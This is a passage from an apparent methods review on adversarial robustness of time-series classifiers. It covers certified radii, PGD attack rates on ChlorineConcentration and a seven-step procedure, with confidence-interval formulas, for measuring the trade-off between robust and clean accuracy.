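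The accuracy lost to certified robustness differs greatly between the two datasets. Raising the noise from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered the single network's accuracy by almost 23 points on ChlorineConcentration but did not lower it on CricketX. The large drop on ChlorineConcentration fits the evidence that some of its series from different classes lie very close together.

The largest radii can be misleading because a classifier that always predicts the same class gets the largest radius the method can give. A network that had nearly stopped using its input could produce the radius of 3.228 and accuracy of 54.8% reported on ChlorineConcentration. The averages also cannot count misclassified series as having a radius of zero. If they did, a network that is 82.3% accurate at a noise level of 0.1 could average at most about 0.21, not 0.230, because the radius at that noise level never seems to exceed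 about 0.25. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by measuring the share of all series that are both correctly classified and certified at a stated radius.

Dong and colleagues also attacked the classifiers with PGD under an L2 limit, using a noise level of 0.4. On ChlorineConcentration with a limit of 0.25, the attack succeeded against 98% of series for a normally trained network, 55% for a single smoothed network and 26% for the self-ensemble. With a limit of 1, the rates rose to 100%, 96% and 87%. These rates don't show how many series each classifier got right before the attack, so they should be read together with the accuracies in the table.

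### A procedure for measuring the trade-off

The following steps avoid most of these problems. Their order matters because a researcher who chooses the budget or the test set after seeing results can pick the one that makes a method look best.

1. **Fix the threat model.** State what the attacker knows, which changes are allowed, and where in the pipeline they occur. Give the budget both in the original units and in standard deviations. Base it on measured noise or on expert judgement of which changes leave the class the same.

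2. **Split the data by subject where needed.** If the classifier will be used on new patients, no patient should appear in both the training and the test set. Otherwise the network can benefit from recognising individuals. Chen, Wang and Wu trained on a person's early sessions or blocks and tested on later ones, which suits a device calibrated for each user but does not show how it would work for a stranger. Set aside validation data according to the same rule.

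3. **Tune both models equally.** Give normal and adversarial training the same preprocessing, the same number of settings to try and the same rule for choosing a checkpoint. If adversarial training starts from a normally trained network, continue training a second copy on unaltered series for equally long. A third copy, trained on random noise of the same size, shows whether any benefit comes from the attacks or simply from having altered series.

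4. **Sweep the training strength.** Train at several budgets or TRADES weights, including small ones, and plot robust accuracy against clean accuracy. A single setting can make a good method look expensive. With the whole curve, a reader can compare two methods at the same clean accuracy.

5. **Attack through the pipeline.** Compute new attacks on every trained network, passing gradients through normalisation and any other preprocessing. Use several step sizes, losses and random starts, and include an attack without gradients. Add steps until accuracy stops falling. Then count a series as robust only if the network classifies it correctly without an attack and under all of them. At a very large budget, accuracy should fall to zero or close to it. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the attack.

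6. **Repeat over seeds.** Train each model at least five times from different random starting weights, using the same seeds for both methods. Suppose that the clean-accuracy costs in five such pairs are 1.0, 2.5, 0.5, 3.0 and 1.5 points. The average is 1.7, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.0. A researcher who had run only one pair could have reported anything from half a point to 3 points.

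7. **Report paired differences with intervals.** If the normally trained model alone is right on $b$ of $n$ test series and the adversarially trained one alone on $c$, an approximate 95% interval for the cost is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} .$$

On Character Trajectories, the two networks made 16 and 40 mistakes on 869 series. If they shared no mistakes, then $b = 40$ and $c = 16$, and clean accuracy falls by 2.8 points, with an interval of 1.1 to 4.4. If they shared all 16, the interval narrows to between 1.7 and 3.9. This formula covers only the choice of test series, so it complements the interval over seeds, and it assumes that the series are independent. Where each person contributes many recordings, researchers should compute one difference per person and base the interval on the variation between people. They should do the same for robust accuracy,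 and report results for each class and each dataset alongside the averages. Publishing every model's prediction for every series, with and without the attack, lets others recalculate the trade-off with a different way of counting.
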